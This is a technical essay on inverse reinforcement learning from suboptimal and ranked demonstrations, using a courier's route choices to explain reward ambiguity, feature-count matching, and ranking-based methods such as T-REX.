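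Shah and colleagues also emphasise that using a neural network loses reward because it only approximates planning. With the optimal demonstrator, an exact model of planning earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while the learned planners earned less than 90 per cent. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That seems right when the exact model is nearly correct, but the same model earned only 8.7 per cent with the noisy version of the optimal demonstrator.

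The fifth row drops the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal. The inferred reward became almost useless, but the predictions were still the most accurate. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and used each method to predict what the optimal demonstrator would do, this version was right 72.4 per cent of the time. The version that started from an optimal planner was right 63.6 per cent of the time, and the exact calculation only 25.7 per cent, though this measure is harsh because many squares have several equally good moves. An observer who chose among these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked one of the worst at finding the reward.

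All the demonstrators in this experiment were simulated, and their biases stayed the same from maze to maze. Shah and colleagues call a constant planner a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

### Reading the algorithm

An observer who could see how a demonstrator makes decisions might need fewer assumptions about the planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker either to win money or to flatter him by losing, and they give two short programs that she might be running.

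The first program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the estimate is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the estimate is below one half. Bob is betting confidently on a hand that is probably weaker than hers, so the first estimate is high, the second is low, and both programs call. The first looks like it belongs to someone who wants to win the money, and the second to someone who wants Bob to have it.

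This reading depends on the programs' labels, which a human brain does not have. If the quantity labelled as Alice's chance of winning in the second program were really Bob's, the program would call when Bob was likely to lose, and Alice would again be trying to win the money.

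## Do unranked suboptimal demonstrations show that a better policy exists?

An observer only needs to know that the optimality gap is above zero to know that the courier could do better. But unranked demonstrations don't show even this, however many there are, unless the observer also assumes something about the courier.

### Five rewards for one courier

For each of five rewards, the table lists the first courier's optimality gap and a planner that would produce the observed 60/40 split between A and B.

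| Reward for A, B, C | Courier's return | Optimality gap | Best policy | A planner that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Any mix of A and B | Always takes a best route and splits ties 60/40 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Always A | Considers only A and B, and picks the better one 60 per cent of the time |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Always B | Considers only A and B, and picks the better one 40 per cent of the time |
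| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Always C | Has never heard of C and splits mornings 60/40 by habit |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Any | Has no preference and splits mornings 60/40 by habit |

All five explanations predict the same record, so the record can't show whether the courier can improve or which route would be better. Unlike the degenerate pairs, these planners are mostly believable, since people do overlook roads, misjudge them and act from habit.

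The same is true of any demonstrator. A constant reward always makes the gap zero. To find a reward that makes it positive, let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, which Kim and colleagues call the occupancy measure. A policy's return is proportional to the sum of r(s, a) d(s, a). Take any policy whose shares d′ differ from the demonstrator's shares d, and let the reward be r = d′ − d. The other policy then beats the demonstrator by an amount proportional to the sum of (d′ − d)², which is positive. For the courier and the policy of always taking C, this reward is (−0.6, −0.4, 1), which gives the courier −0.52 and the other policy 1. The observer can't exclude this reward, because any reward fits any behaviour with some planner. The only exception is an environment where every policy has the same shares, for instance because each state allows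 only one action.

The demonstrations also don't determine the size of the gap, even after the observer fixes the scale of the reward. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fixes the scale by making the absolute values of the reward's weights add up to one, but notes that this excludes only the zero reward. On that scale, the courier's gap could still be anything from 0 to 1.

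### What the word "suboptimal" adds

Suppose someone who knows what the courier wants tells the observer only that the courier is suboptimal. This rules out the first and last rows of the table. The best choices in the other three rows are A, B and C respectively, so the observer now knows that a better policy exists but not what it is.

The observer also couldn't safely recommend any change. Any new policy must take at least one of A and B less often than the courier does. If that route is the only one with a reward, the new policy does worse, even though the courier was suboptimal. Averaging over the possibilities doesn't help either. If the observer thinks that exactly one route is worth 1 and that each route is equally likely to be it, every policy, including the courier's, has an expected return of one third.

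If there are only two routes and a courier always takes A, calling the demonstrations "suboptimal" implies that B is better. The label no longer identifies the better route if there is a third one, or if the courier already uses both A and B.

Even the exact size of the gap may not show how to improve the policy. Suppose the observer knows that the best route is worth 1, the worst is worth 0 and the courier's gap is 0.4. The reward could be (1, 0, 0), so that the courier should always take A, or it could be (1/3, 1, 0), so that the courier gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and should always take B.

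An upper limit on the gap is even weaker evidence that a better policy exists. Kim and colleagues combine such limits for several demonstrators, but a uniform reward satisfies all of them, so no number of upper limits can show that improvement is possible.

In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a learned policy to beat the demonstrator's average. For a single choice like the courier's, the condition is that the optimality gap exceeds twice the largest error in the learned reward, plus a term for how far the learned policy's feature counts are from the optimal policy's. If the true reward is (1, 0, 0) and the learned one is (0.9, 0.1, 0), the largest error is 0.1. The learned policy always takes A, as the optimal policy does, so the second term is zero. The gap of 0.4 exceeds the required 0.2, so the learned policy is guaranteed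 to beat the demonstrator's average. With a learned reward of (0.7, 0.3, 0), the required gap rises to 0.6 and the guarantee no longer applies, although always taking A would still be an improvement.

This theorem explains why a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a nearly perfect one. But an observer who has only the demonstrations can't check the theorem's condition, because both the gap and the error depend on the true reward.

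### Experts and novices in one pool

Suppose two couriers made the record. One drove on 60 mornings and always took A, and the other drove on 40 and always took B. The observer knows that one is an expert who takes the best route and the other is a novice, but not which is which. The best route is A if the first courier is the expert and B if the second is, and the record is the same in both cases.

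Knowing who the expert is would make the novice's behaviour useful too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that observing suboptimal agents alongside an optimal one can significantly reduce ambiguity about the reward. Suppose the expert takes A, which is worth 1, and the novice takes B and falls at most 0.2 short of the best return. B must then be worth at least 0.8, which the expert's behaviour alone would not reveal. If the labels were swapped, the same reasoning would make B worth 1 and A at least 0.8.

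Methods for unlabelled pools usually break this symmetry by assuming that most of the demonstrations are good. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives the example of taxi drivers. Most drivers know the roads and try to reach the destination efficiently, but a few are new and mistaken about the roads, and a few deliberately take detours to raise the fare.

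Their method gives each recorded action its own reliability between 0 and 1, which plays the role of β in the Boltzmann model. The prior strongly favours reliabilities near 1 but allows a few near 0. The algorithm alternates between estimating the reward and estimating the reliabilities, so it gradually comes to ignore actions that don't fit the rest.

A simplified version shows how strongly the conclusion depends on the assumption. Suppose each of the 100 choices is either reliable, meaning the courier takes the best route, or random, meaning each of the three routes has probability one third. If A is best, the observer can treat 60 choices as reliable and must treat 40 as random. If B is best, the observer can treat only 40 as reliable and must treat 60 as random. The second explanation needs 20 more random choices, so the record is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times less probable under it.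 The observer becomes almost certain that A is best, but only because the model does not allow for a courier who is reliably wrong.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that their method could help detect fraudulent drivers, but it might flag honest drivers instead in a city where most drivers padded their fares.

Choi, Lee and Oh (2019), in *Robust Learning from Demonstrations with Mixed Qualities Using Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, also learn from unlabeled demonstrations of varying proficiency. They model the policies behind the demonstrations as correlated, estimate the correlations, and use a sparsity constraint to recover a single expert policy. Brown and colleagues note that both this method and that of Zheng and colleagues can identify the anomalous demonstrations only if most of the demonstrations are expert.

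It is reasonable to assume that most demonstrators are experts if they are taxi drivers, who do the job every day, but much less so if they are guiding a robot's arm through a household chore for the first time or playing a difficult video game. When the assumption does hold, there is little room for improvement. If most demonstrators are near-optimal, a policy learned after discarding the bad demonstrations may beat the pool's average, but it can't do much better than a typical demonstrator.

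### Making the demonstrator look good

When the data don't determine the gap between the demonstrator's performance and the optimum, standard IRL methods choose a reward under which the gap is small. Ng and Russell's condition sets it to zero, while Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models favour rewards under which frequent actions are good. Brown and colleagues grant that maximum-entropy methods tolerate occasional mistakes, but object that they still tie the learner's performance to the demonstrator's.

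Neither assuming optimality nor using the Boltzmann model would lead anyone to try C, even if C is the best route. Under the Boltzmann model, the courier can improve, but only by taking their most common route more often.

More demonstrations of the same kind don't correct this. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) reports a test of Bayesian IRL, which estimates how probable each reward is given the demonstrations, usually with a Boltzmann model of the demonstrator. The test used suboptimal demonstrations in 100 random grid worlds of 36 squares each. The learned policy fell short of the best possible return by an average of 3.5 with two demonstrations, 2.8 with ten, and 3.2 with thirty. A related method that also used a ranking of the demonstrations reduced the shortfall to nearly zero.

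Brown's dissertation develops a method for bounding how far any given policy falls short of the best one. The method draws many rewards from the distribution that Bayesian IRL produces and calculates the policy's shortfall under each. It then takes a high percentile of these shortfalls, with an allowance for sampling error, as an upper bound that should hold with high confidence.

The bound depends on β, which the observer must supply. Multiplying β by 100 divides the courier's estimated gap by 100. Brown reports that unless β is tuned correctly, the method performs worse as the demonstrations become more suboptimal. Those are the demonstrations for which an estimate of the gap would be most useful.

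### Why matching the demonstrator is a ceiling

Abbeel and Ng's method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids the question of which reward is correct. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their unknown weights. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can be taken outside the sum:

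J(π | R) = E[ w · φ(s₀) + γ w · φ(s₁) + γ² w · φ(s₂) + … ] = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) is the policy's feature counts. The difference between a learned policy π and the demonstrator's policy π_D is then

J(π | R) − J(π_D | R) = w · (μ(π) − μ(π_D))

If two policies have equal feature counts, their returns are equal for every weight vector w. If the counts are within a distance ε of each other and w has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng require only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the reward, not that it succeeds. A policy that matches a suboptimal demonstrator's feature counts therefore has the same return as the demonstrator.

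This ceiling comes from requiring a guarantee under every possible set of weights. If a policy's feature counts differ from the demonstrator's, the policy does worse when the weights are proportional to μ(π_D) − μ(π), because the formula then gives a negative difference. Only a policy with matching counts is guaranteed to do no worse under all weights, and such a policy can't do better.

Suppose again that driving time is the only feature. The courier averages 24 minutes, and always taking A would cut this to 20. That would be better if the courier wants to arrive quickly, but worse if the courier is paid by the hour and likes driving. In both cases, any policy that averages 24 minutes is as good as the courier's.

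A mix of A and C can also average 24 minutes, but it is worse than the courier's own policy if the courier dislikes the steep hill on C. The guarantee covers only rewards that the chosen features can express. Abbeel and Ng show that when the features cannot express part of the reward, the possible loss grows in proportion to that part.

Abbeel and Ng nevertheless conclude that their algorithm finds a policy comparable to or better than the expert's. For example, suppose the algorithm starts with the policy of always taking B. It searches for weights under which the courier beats that policy by the largest margin, and so gives driving time a negative weight. It then computes the best policy for that weight, which is always taking A. The courier's 24 minutes lie between the two policies' 20 and 30, so no weight makes the courier better than both, and the algorithm stops.

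Whether or not the courier likes driving, one of the two policies the algorithm has found is better than the courier's, but the demonstrations don't determine which. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could test the policies and pick an acceptable one. A designer who picks the policy of always taking A improves on the courier by adding the judgement that short drives are good. Without a designer, the algorithm can mix the policies to match the courier's feature counts, which here means taking A on 60 per cent of mornings and B on 40 per cent, as the courier does.

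*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) claims the same performance guarantees as earlier methods. Like them, its method matches feature counts, so it has the same upper limit on performance under rewards that the features can express.

Matching reproduces bad behaviour, as Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many cars as possible. In that style, the demonstrator was colliding with other cars about 12 per cent of the time, and the learned policy about 13 per cent. This was a success, since the aim was to reproduce the style. But a driver who kept trying and failing to avoid the other cars could have left the same record, and the algorithm would have reproduced those collisions too.

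A learner avoids this problem if it knows which features are good and which are bad. According to Brown and colleagues, Syed and Schapire proved that such a learner can find a policy guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. In the courier example, the learner would only need to know that driving time is bad.

The ceiling can also be mistaken for proof that a policy is good. For weights of limited size, Brown bounds how far one policy falls short of another by the largest difference between their feature counts. When the other policy is the demonstrator's, this also bounds the shortfall from the optimum only if the demonstrator is optimal. A perfect copy of the courier has a bound of zero, but if the true reward is (0, 0, 1), the copy and the courier both fall short of the optimum by 1.

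### When averaging beats every demonstration

Unranked demonstrations do lead to a better policy in one important case. Suppose a courier's route has 50 junctions, each with a right turn and a wrong turn that adds a minute before rejoining the route. The courier knows the way but randomly takes the wrong turn at one junction in ten, losing an average of five minutes per trip. An observer records 15 trips, then takes the turn the courier took most often at each junction.

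The chance that the courier slipped at a given junction on most of the 15 trips is about 1 in 30,000, so the chance that the majority choice is right at all 50 junctions is about 99.8 per cent. The chance that any of the 15 trips was faultless is only about 7.5 per cent. The combined policy will therefore usually beat even the best recorded trip, even though nobody has ranked the trips.

This depends on choosing the most common action at each junction. A policy that instead copies the observed frequencies still slips at one junction in ten, because it reproduces the demonstrated slips.

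The vote also depends on three assumptions about the planner:

- At every junction, the courier takes the right turn more often than the wrong one. A courier who was wrong nine times in ten could leave the same record, and the vote would then pick the wrong turn everywhere.
- The slips are independent from trip to trip. If the courier misreads the same sign every day, the vote preserves the mistake.
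- The variation is a mistake. If the courier leaves the usual road only when it is blocked, the vote removes sensible behaviour.

An observer can partly check the second assumption by looking at whether deviations in the record tend to occur together. But the record can't show that the deviations are mistakes, because a courier who likes variety could deviate just as randomly. For the courier with three routes, a vote means always taking A, which raises the return from 0.6 to 1 under (1, 0, 0) and lowers it from 0.4 to 0 under (0, 1, 0).

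Voting can reduce performance even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Abbeel and Ng divided a large grid into regions of 256 squares each and used an optimal expert's most frequent action throughout each region. The resulting policy never reached the expert's performance, because one action per region was too coarse to represent what the expert did.

A vote also fails when most demonstrators miss the same opportunity. Kim and colleagues built a grid with 20 shortcut portals and simulated 20 demonstrators who each knew about a different one. A vote would therefore ignore every shortcut, even though the demonstrators together know the best policy.

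When a maximum-entropy model was fitted to these demonstrations, the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward by 0.564 with one demonstrator and still by 0.550 with all 20. In a second experiment, a language model was trained on demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The maximum-entropy reward was higher for the optimal answer than for a slightly worse one only 32 per cent of the time, while a constant reward would have scored 50 per cent.

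Kim and colleagues' own method cut the shortfall in the grid from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators grew. But it used a limit on each demonstrator's optimality gap as well as the demonstrations. From the rewards that satisfied these limits, it then selected one that put the demonstrators as far as possible above a baseline policy. This step relied on the assumption that the baseline was worse than the demonstrators, which is already a simple ranking.

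## How does a ranking narrow the possible rewards?

Suppose the courier tells the observer, truthfully, that mornings on route A go strictly better than mornings on route B. The courier gives no reason, doesn't say how much better, and doesn't mention C. This one ranked pair shows that a better policy than the courier's exists, which no number of unranked mornings could show.

Before seeing the ranking, the observer could not choose among five possible rewards for routes A, B and C. Ranking A above B rules out four of them, because A and B are equally good under (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and B is better under (0, 1, 0). The only remaining reward is (1, 0, 0), under which A is better.

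Those five rewards were only examples. Infinitely many others put A above B, including (1, 0, 5) and (−3, −4, 0). But the observer can now compare the courier with someone who always takes A:

r_A − (0.6 r_A + 0.4 r_B) = 0.4 (r_A − r_B)

This difference is positive under every surviving reward, so always taking A must beat the courier's average. The observer doesn't need to know why the courier takes B on 40 per cent of mornings, because the calculation doesn't use the planner.

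This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that any reward fits any behaviour. The observer makes a normative assumption by accepting the courier's statement as true, instead of treating it as more behaviour that some planner could have produced.

Always taking A is a safe improvement on the courier's average, but it may still be far from optimal. C could beat even the courier's best mornings, since the ranking puts no limit on r_C in either direction. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the regret of always taking A could be almost 2, when C is worth 1 and the other two routes are worth about −1. An observer who wanted to limit the worst-case regret would toss a coin between A and C, which lowers it to 1, compared with a minimum of 4/3 without the ranking. But the coin toss might do worse than the courier. Under (1, 0, 0), it earns 0.5 and the courier earns 0.6.

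### A route that nobody has tried

The observer can learn about C only if something links it to the ranked routes, such as shared features. Suppose each route has two features: the time it saves compared with a 40-minute drive, in units of ten minutes, and its number of tolls. The reward is w₁ × time saved + w₂ × tolls, where the weights w₁ and w₂ are unknown. Route A takes 20 minutes and B takes 30, and neither has a toll, so their features are (2, 0) and (1, 0).

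The ranking now implies that 2w₁ > w₁, so w₁ must be positive. Suppose C is a new tunnel that takes ten minutes and has no toll, so its features are (3, 0). Its reward is 3w₁, which is more than A's 2w₁. The observer can conclude that C is better than every recorded morning's drive, although nobody has driven it.

If the tunnel has a toll, its features are (3, 1), and it beats A only if w₁ + w₂ is positive, meaning that saving ten minutes is worth more to the courier than avoiding one toll. The ranking doesn't show whether this is true, because neither ranked route has a toll.

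The observer could determine whether the tunnel is better than A without anyone driving through it. Suppose the courier has also tried a 20-minute road with one toll, whose features are (2, 1), and ranks it above B. Those two routes differ by ten minutes and one toll, the same as the difference between the tunnel and A. The second ranking therefore implies that w₁ + w₂ is positive and that the tunnel is better than A.

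So extrapolating beyond the best demonstration depends on the features as well as the ranking. If the courier also cares about something the two features leave out, such as avoiding tunnels, the conclusion can be wrong even though the ranking is correct.

### Half-spaces

Brown and colleagues describe the effect of a ranking geometrically in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations. Write Φ(τ) for the discounted feature totals of a recorded demonstration τ, so that its return is w · Φ(τ). If demonstration τ₂ is better than τ₁, then

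w · (Φ(τ₂) − Φ(τ₁)) > 0

The weights that satisfy this inequality fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The boundary is perpendicular to the difference between the two demonstrations' features. In the courier's case the difference is (1, 0), so the remaining weights are those to the right of the vertical axis. Each further ranked pair adds a boundary, and only the weights on the correct side of all of them remain.

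The zero reward lies on every such boundary, so a single strict ranking excludes it. Brown and colleagues add that a strict ranking also excludes constant rewards. This is true when the two demonstrations are equally long. But in a video game where better players survive longer, a constant positive reward would rank the players correctly even though it rewards every state equally.

Because the boundary passes through the origin, a single strict ranking also rules out at least one of w and −w for every reward w. Neither observing more behaviour nor preferring simple explanations could reliably do this. Like behaviour, the ranking doesn't determine the reward's scale.

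Consistent strict rankings guarantee that one policy is better than another exactly when the difference between their feature counts is a sum of positive multiples of ranked differences. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The toll-free tunnel differs from A by (1, 0), which is the ranked difference itself, so the ranking guarantees that this tunnel is better than A. There is no such guarantee for the tunnel with a toll, because it differs from A by (1, 1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0).

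The first calculation in this example works the same way. When each route has its own reward, A and B differ by (1, −1, 0), and always taking A differs from the courier's policy by (0.4, −0.4, 0), which is 0.4 times that difference. Always taking C differs from always taking A by (−1, 0, 1), which is not a positive multiple of (1, −1, 0).

When the rankings leave a question open, an observer can still use a prior to judge which answer is more likely. If all directions of (w₁, w₂) were equally probable beforehand, the tunnel with a toll would beat A for three quarters of the surviving weights. That figure depends on the prior, and someone who thinks most couriers hate tolls would reasonably choose a different prior.

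### What an expert's choices conceal

An expert's behaviour also limits the possible rewards to an intersection of half-spaces. If the expert's policy is optimal, its return is at least as high as that of every other policy, and each of these comparisons is a weak inequality of the same form. But they all involve the expert's policy, so the data don't compare inferior policies with each other.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) gives an example in which an expert's demonstrations don't show how bad the other actions are. From a starting state, an agent can take action a, b or c, and each leads to a different state with its own reward. The expert takes a. Action b is far worse than c, with true rewards of, say, 1 for a, −100 for b and 0 for c. An IRL algorithm that sees only the expert may return the reward (1, 0, 0), which makes the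 expert's policy optimal but gives b and c the same value.

The error matters only once something changes, as with the courier's closed road. Brown and colleagues imagine that action a starts leading to the same state as b. A machine with the reward (1, 0, 0) may then choose an action that loses 100 under the true reward. If the algorithm had also received demonstrations of b and c, with c ranked above b, every reward consistent with the ranking would have made the machine choose c.

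Brown and colleagues combine the two halves of this example in their Proposition 1. There are environments in which a learned reward makes the expert's policy optimal yet gives the same return to two other policies, one of which is really much worse. Enforcing the ranking of all three makes the learned returns differ in the right direction. (The proof in their appendix swaps the labels of the two inferior demonstrations, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

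The proposition establishes only that such environments exist, not that every IRL method would return (1, 0, 0), although Ng and Russell's selection rule did return a multiple of that reward for the courier who always takes A. The ranking also recovers only part of the information that is lost according to the proposition's first half. One policy is much worse than the other under the true reward, but the ranking implies only that it is worse, so a learned reward of −0.001 for b would satisfy the ranking just as −100 would.

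Castro and colleagues submitted the paper containing this proposition to a conference in 2011, but the conference rejected it. Castro posted the paper eight years later, after Daniel Brown asked how to cite the proposition. He warns in a preface that he would not send the paper out for review in its present form.

The paper also contains an early method for learning from ranks. It sorts demonstrators into several ranks and finds weights that maximize the gaps between the returns of neighbouring ranks. The weight vector can have length at most 1, and the method allows some demonstrators to be misplaced, with a penalty.

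Castro and colleagues tested a method that learns from ranked policies in a room of 16 by 16 squares, where even rows were better than odd ones. The optimal policy did not reveal this difference, so they added three worse kinds of policy. One moved right along even rows, and another, ranked lower, moved right along odd rows. Comparing those two isolates the effect of the rows. The ranking method learned to prefer even rows, and its policies did at least 20 per cent better than those from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which learned only from the expert.

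They also had a practical source of ranks, the GPS records of 5,000 taxis in Hangzhou. They ranked drivers by the share of the day each spent without a passenger, assuming that a driver with little empty time probably has a good way of finding customers.

### Ranking every policy

Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of the set of weights w that remain possible, with the length of w limited to 1 so that the volume is finite. Their Proposition 2 is that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing which policy is optimal.

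The proof takes only a few lines. Let H* be the set of weights under which the policy π* is optimal, so that

w · (Φ(π*) − Φ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π

A total ranking of all policies has π* at the top, so it implies all of these inequalities, as well as others between the policies below π*. The set of weights that satisfy the ranking is therefore a subset of H*, so its volume is no larger than that of H*.

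If each of the three routes has its own weight, A is best in a third of the weight space. If the observer also learns that B is better than C, a sixth of the space is left, so the full ranking halves the remaining ambiguity. With only two routes, the ranking would add nothing, because knowing the best route already gives the order. This is why the proposition has a weak inequality. Brown's dissertation introduces it as showing that a ranking leaves less ambiguity, but the proof there also establishes only that a ranking leaves no more.

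A total ranking is a strong assumption. An environment with ten states and three actions per state has 59,049 deterministic policies, and nobody could put them all in order. If the ranking also covered policies that choose actions at random, it would be the complete ordering of policies, which fixes the courier's reward up to scale and an added constant. The remaining volume would then be zero, but only because the observer had started with all the information IRL was supposed to provide.

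The proposition also does not apply to a handful of ranked demonstrations that leave out the optimal policy, which is the usual situation with suboptimal demonstrators. Such a ranking can be less informative than a single optimal demonstration. Suppose A is the best route. An observer who learns only that B is better than C is left with half of the space, while one optimal demonstration would have left a third.

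### Seven comparisons or ninety-nine?

Since nobody can rank everything, it matters how quickly a few comparisons reduce the ambiguity. Brown and colleagues' Corollary 1 gives an optimistic answer. To reduce the ambiguity by x per cent, it suffices to have

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

random comparisons. Removing 90 per cent of it takes about three and removing 99 per cent about seven, because each comparison halves what is left.

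The halving comes from several simplifications. Brown and colleagues replace the continuous space of weights with a finite number of candidate rewards. They draw comparisons at random from all correctly ranked pairs of trajectories, where a trajectory is any sequence of states and actions that the environment allows. They assume that there are very many such comparisons, nearly all the candidates are wrong, and each comparison contradicts half of them. They also assume that the wrong candidates are spread evenly over the comparisons, so a random comparison is equally likely to eliminate any of them. A wrong candidate then survives each comparison with probability 1/2, and k comparisons with probability 1/2^k.

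The doubtful assumption is that of an even spread. A candidate that points in almost the same direction as the true weights gives the same result as they do in nearly every comparison, so it is much harder to eliminate than one that points the opposite way.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two weights, and the comparisons are evenly spread over all directions. If a candidate is at an angle of θ degrees from the truth, a random comparison contradicts it with probability θ/180. A candidate 90 degrees away survives seven comparisons with probability 1/128, as the corollary assumes, but one 18 degrees away survives them with probability 0.9⁷, or 48 per cent. The average over all angles is

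∫₀¹ (1 − u)^k du = 1 / (k + 1), where u = θ/180

After seven comparisons, an eighth of the candidates remain on average, not a 128th. Removing 99 per cent of them takes 99 comparisons.

The corollary is more accurate when there are many weights. In a space of many dimensions, almost all directions are nearly at right angles to the true one, so for almost any given candidate, a random comparison has close to a one-half chance of contradicting it. The halving still slows eventually, because the last candidates to be ruled out are those closest to the truth.

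The table gives the results of the same calculation for three problem sizes. The last column shows how often a surviving reward, picked at random, would rank the next random pair correctly.

| Number of weights | Random comparisons needed to remove 99 per cent | Next pair ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 99 per cent |
| 3 | 21 | 92 per cent |
| 100 | 7 | 51 per cent |

With 100 weights, seven comparisons are enough, but the surviving rewards are hardly better than guesses. If the next comparison will eliminate half of them, a typical survivor has an even chance of ranking that pair incorrectly. The percentage of ambiguity removed is therefore a poor measure of what an observer has learned, and the corollary's formula is most accurate when the remaining rewards are still nearly useless.

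An observer who can choose the comparisons does much better. With two weights, the remaining directions form a wedge, and the observer can ask for a comparison whose boundary cuts it in half, much as Amin and Singh's gambles halved the range of possible rewards. Seven such comparisons leave 1/128 of the directions, all close to the true one.

The comparisons in recorded demonstrations are neither random nor well chosen. Brown and colleagues call sampling random constraints on the true reward infeasible in practice. A ranking also contains fewer separate constraints than its number of pairs suggests. Twelve ranked demonstrations form 66 pairs, but if the third is better than the second and the second is better than the first, the third must be better than the first. The 11 comparisons between neighbours therefore rule out every reward that the full 66 do. If the demonstrations also resemble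 one another, several of these 11 may rule out almost the same rewards.

### From constraints to a loss function

For a task such as a video game, nobody can list the relevant features in advance or calculate the set of surviving weights. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Brown and colleagues turn the ranking into a training objective for a neural network instead. Their method is called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. The network receives a state and outputs an estimated reward. Let Ĵ(τ) be the sum of these estimates along a demonstration τ. For each pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the model gives the ranking the probability

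P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = exp(Ĵ(τⱼ)) / [exp(Ĵ(τᵢ)) + exp(Ĵ(τⱼ))]

Training minimizes the loss, which is the sum of −log P over all ranked pairs. Each pair's contribution depends only on the margin, which is the better demonstration's estimated return minus the worse one's. The contribution is 1.31 for a margin of −1, 0.69 for a margin of 0, 0.31 for a margin of 1 and 0.007 for a margin of 5.

Each term in the loss is a soft half-space constraint. An estimate on the wrong side of the boundary has a larger loss than one on the right side, but it is still allowed. This is useful when a ranking contains mistakes. If one person ranks A above B and another ranks B above A, no reward satisfies both constraints, but the loss still has a minimum.

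The formula is the Boltzmann model again, with β equal to 1, but it describes the person who ranks the demonstrations rather than the demonstrator. T-REX makes no assumption about how the demonstrator chose.

If the rankings were random in this way, we could infer the size of the differences in return from how often each ranking occurred, as we can from the frequencies of a Boltzmann-rational courier's choices. Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons without such noise reveal only the order of the returns. A single fixed ranking contains no frequencies, so the exact differences in return that T-REX learns from it depend on the network and on when training stops.

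T-REX needs many examples to train a network but may have only a few demonstrations, so it compares fragments of them. In tests on simulated robots, Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step fragments from as few as nine demonstrations, and gave each fragment the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, because a fragment of a good demonstration can be worse than a fragment of a bad one. The method relies on the labels being right often enough for the errors to average out.

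Training only has to classify pairs, so unlike many IRL algorithms, it does not have to compute an optimal policy for every candidate reward. It doesn't require the demonstrator's actions either, and Brown notes that a partial ranking is enough. After training, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return under the learned reward. In the tests, that policy often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

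The search can go beyond the demonstrations for the same reason that the observer could recommend the toll-free tunnel. The learned reward favors whatever distinguishes the better demonstrations from the worse ones, and a policy can produce more of it than any demonstrator did. The softened constraints, like the strict ones, can leave a weight undetermined. For routes A and B, with features (2, 0) and (1, 0), the loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁)), which does not contain w₂. Training increases w₁, the weight on time saved, but leaves w₂, the weight on tolls, at its starting value, which can determine whether the machine takes the toll tunnel.

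## What does a ranking leave undecided?

The courier said that mornings on route A go better than mornings on route B. This showed that a better policy exists, because the courier can take A every morning. A ranking shows much less when one morning went better than another for reasons other than the courier's choices.

### Luck

Suppose again that route A crosses a bridge that is open nine mornings in ten. The courier always takes A and truthfully reports that mornings go better when the bridge is open. This ranking helps identify the reward, because it rules out a constant reward of 10 for A, which the courier's behaviour alone could not distinguish from a reward of 11 when the bridge is open and 1 when it is closed. But the courier can't control the bridge, so if B is worth 8, nobody can do better than A's average of 10. The optimality gap is therefore zero, even though some mornings rank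 strictly above others.

If chance plays no part and every demonstration starts in the same state, a strict ranking shows that the demonstrator could do better. Repeating the better demonstration move for move would earn its higher return every time, but the demonstrator sometimes produces the worse one, so its average return must be below the best possible. This inference fails when the starting states differ, as it does in the bridge example, because a demonstrator that starts in an easier state may score more without playing better.

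When outcomes depend on chance, even a complete ranking may also leave the best policy undetermined. Suppose the courier now uses both routes and ranks all three kinds of morning: A with the bridge open, then B, then A with the bridge closed. Rewards of 11, 8 and 1 fit this ranking and make A the better route, with an average of 10. Rewards of 11, 10.5 and 1 also fit it but make B the better route, so the observer doesn't know which to recommend. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are insufficient for finding an optimal policy in environments with chance events, because they give the order of the returns but not the size of the differences.

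The observer could settle this by asking the courier to compare gambles instead of individual mornings. Asking whether the courier prefers route A with a nine-in-ten chance of an open bridge, or route B for certain, would compare the two policies directly.

### The person who ranks

Ranking is also behaviour, so the theorem that any reward fits any behaviour applies to choosing the better of two mornings as much as to choosing a route. A courier with reward −R who always names the worse morning as the better one produces the same ranking as an honest courier with reward R.

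Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe demonstrations and comparisons with a single formula. A person picks an option c from a set C, and a "grounding function" ψ gives the trajectory that each option stands for. The probability of picking c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum covers every option c′ in C. In a comparison, C contains the two trajectories that the person sees. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory that the person could have produced. Even switching off a robot fits the formula, as a choice between the trajectory the robot was about to follow and one in which it stays where it is.

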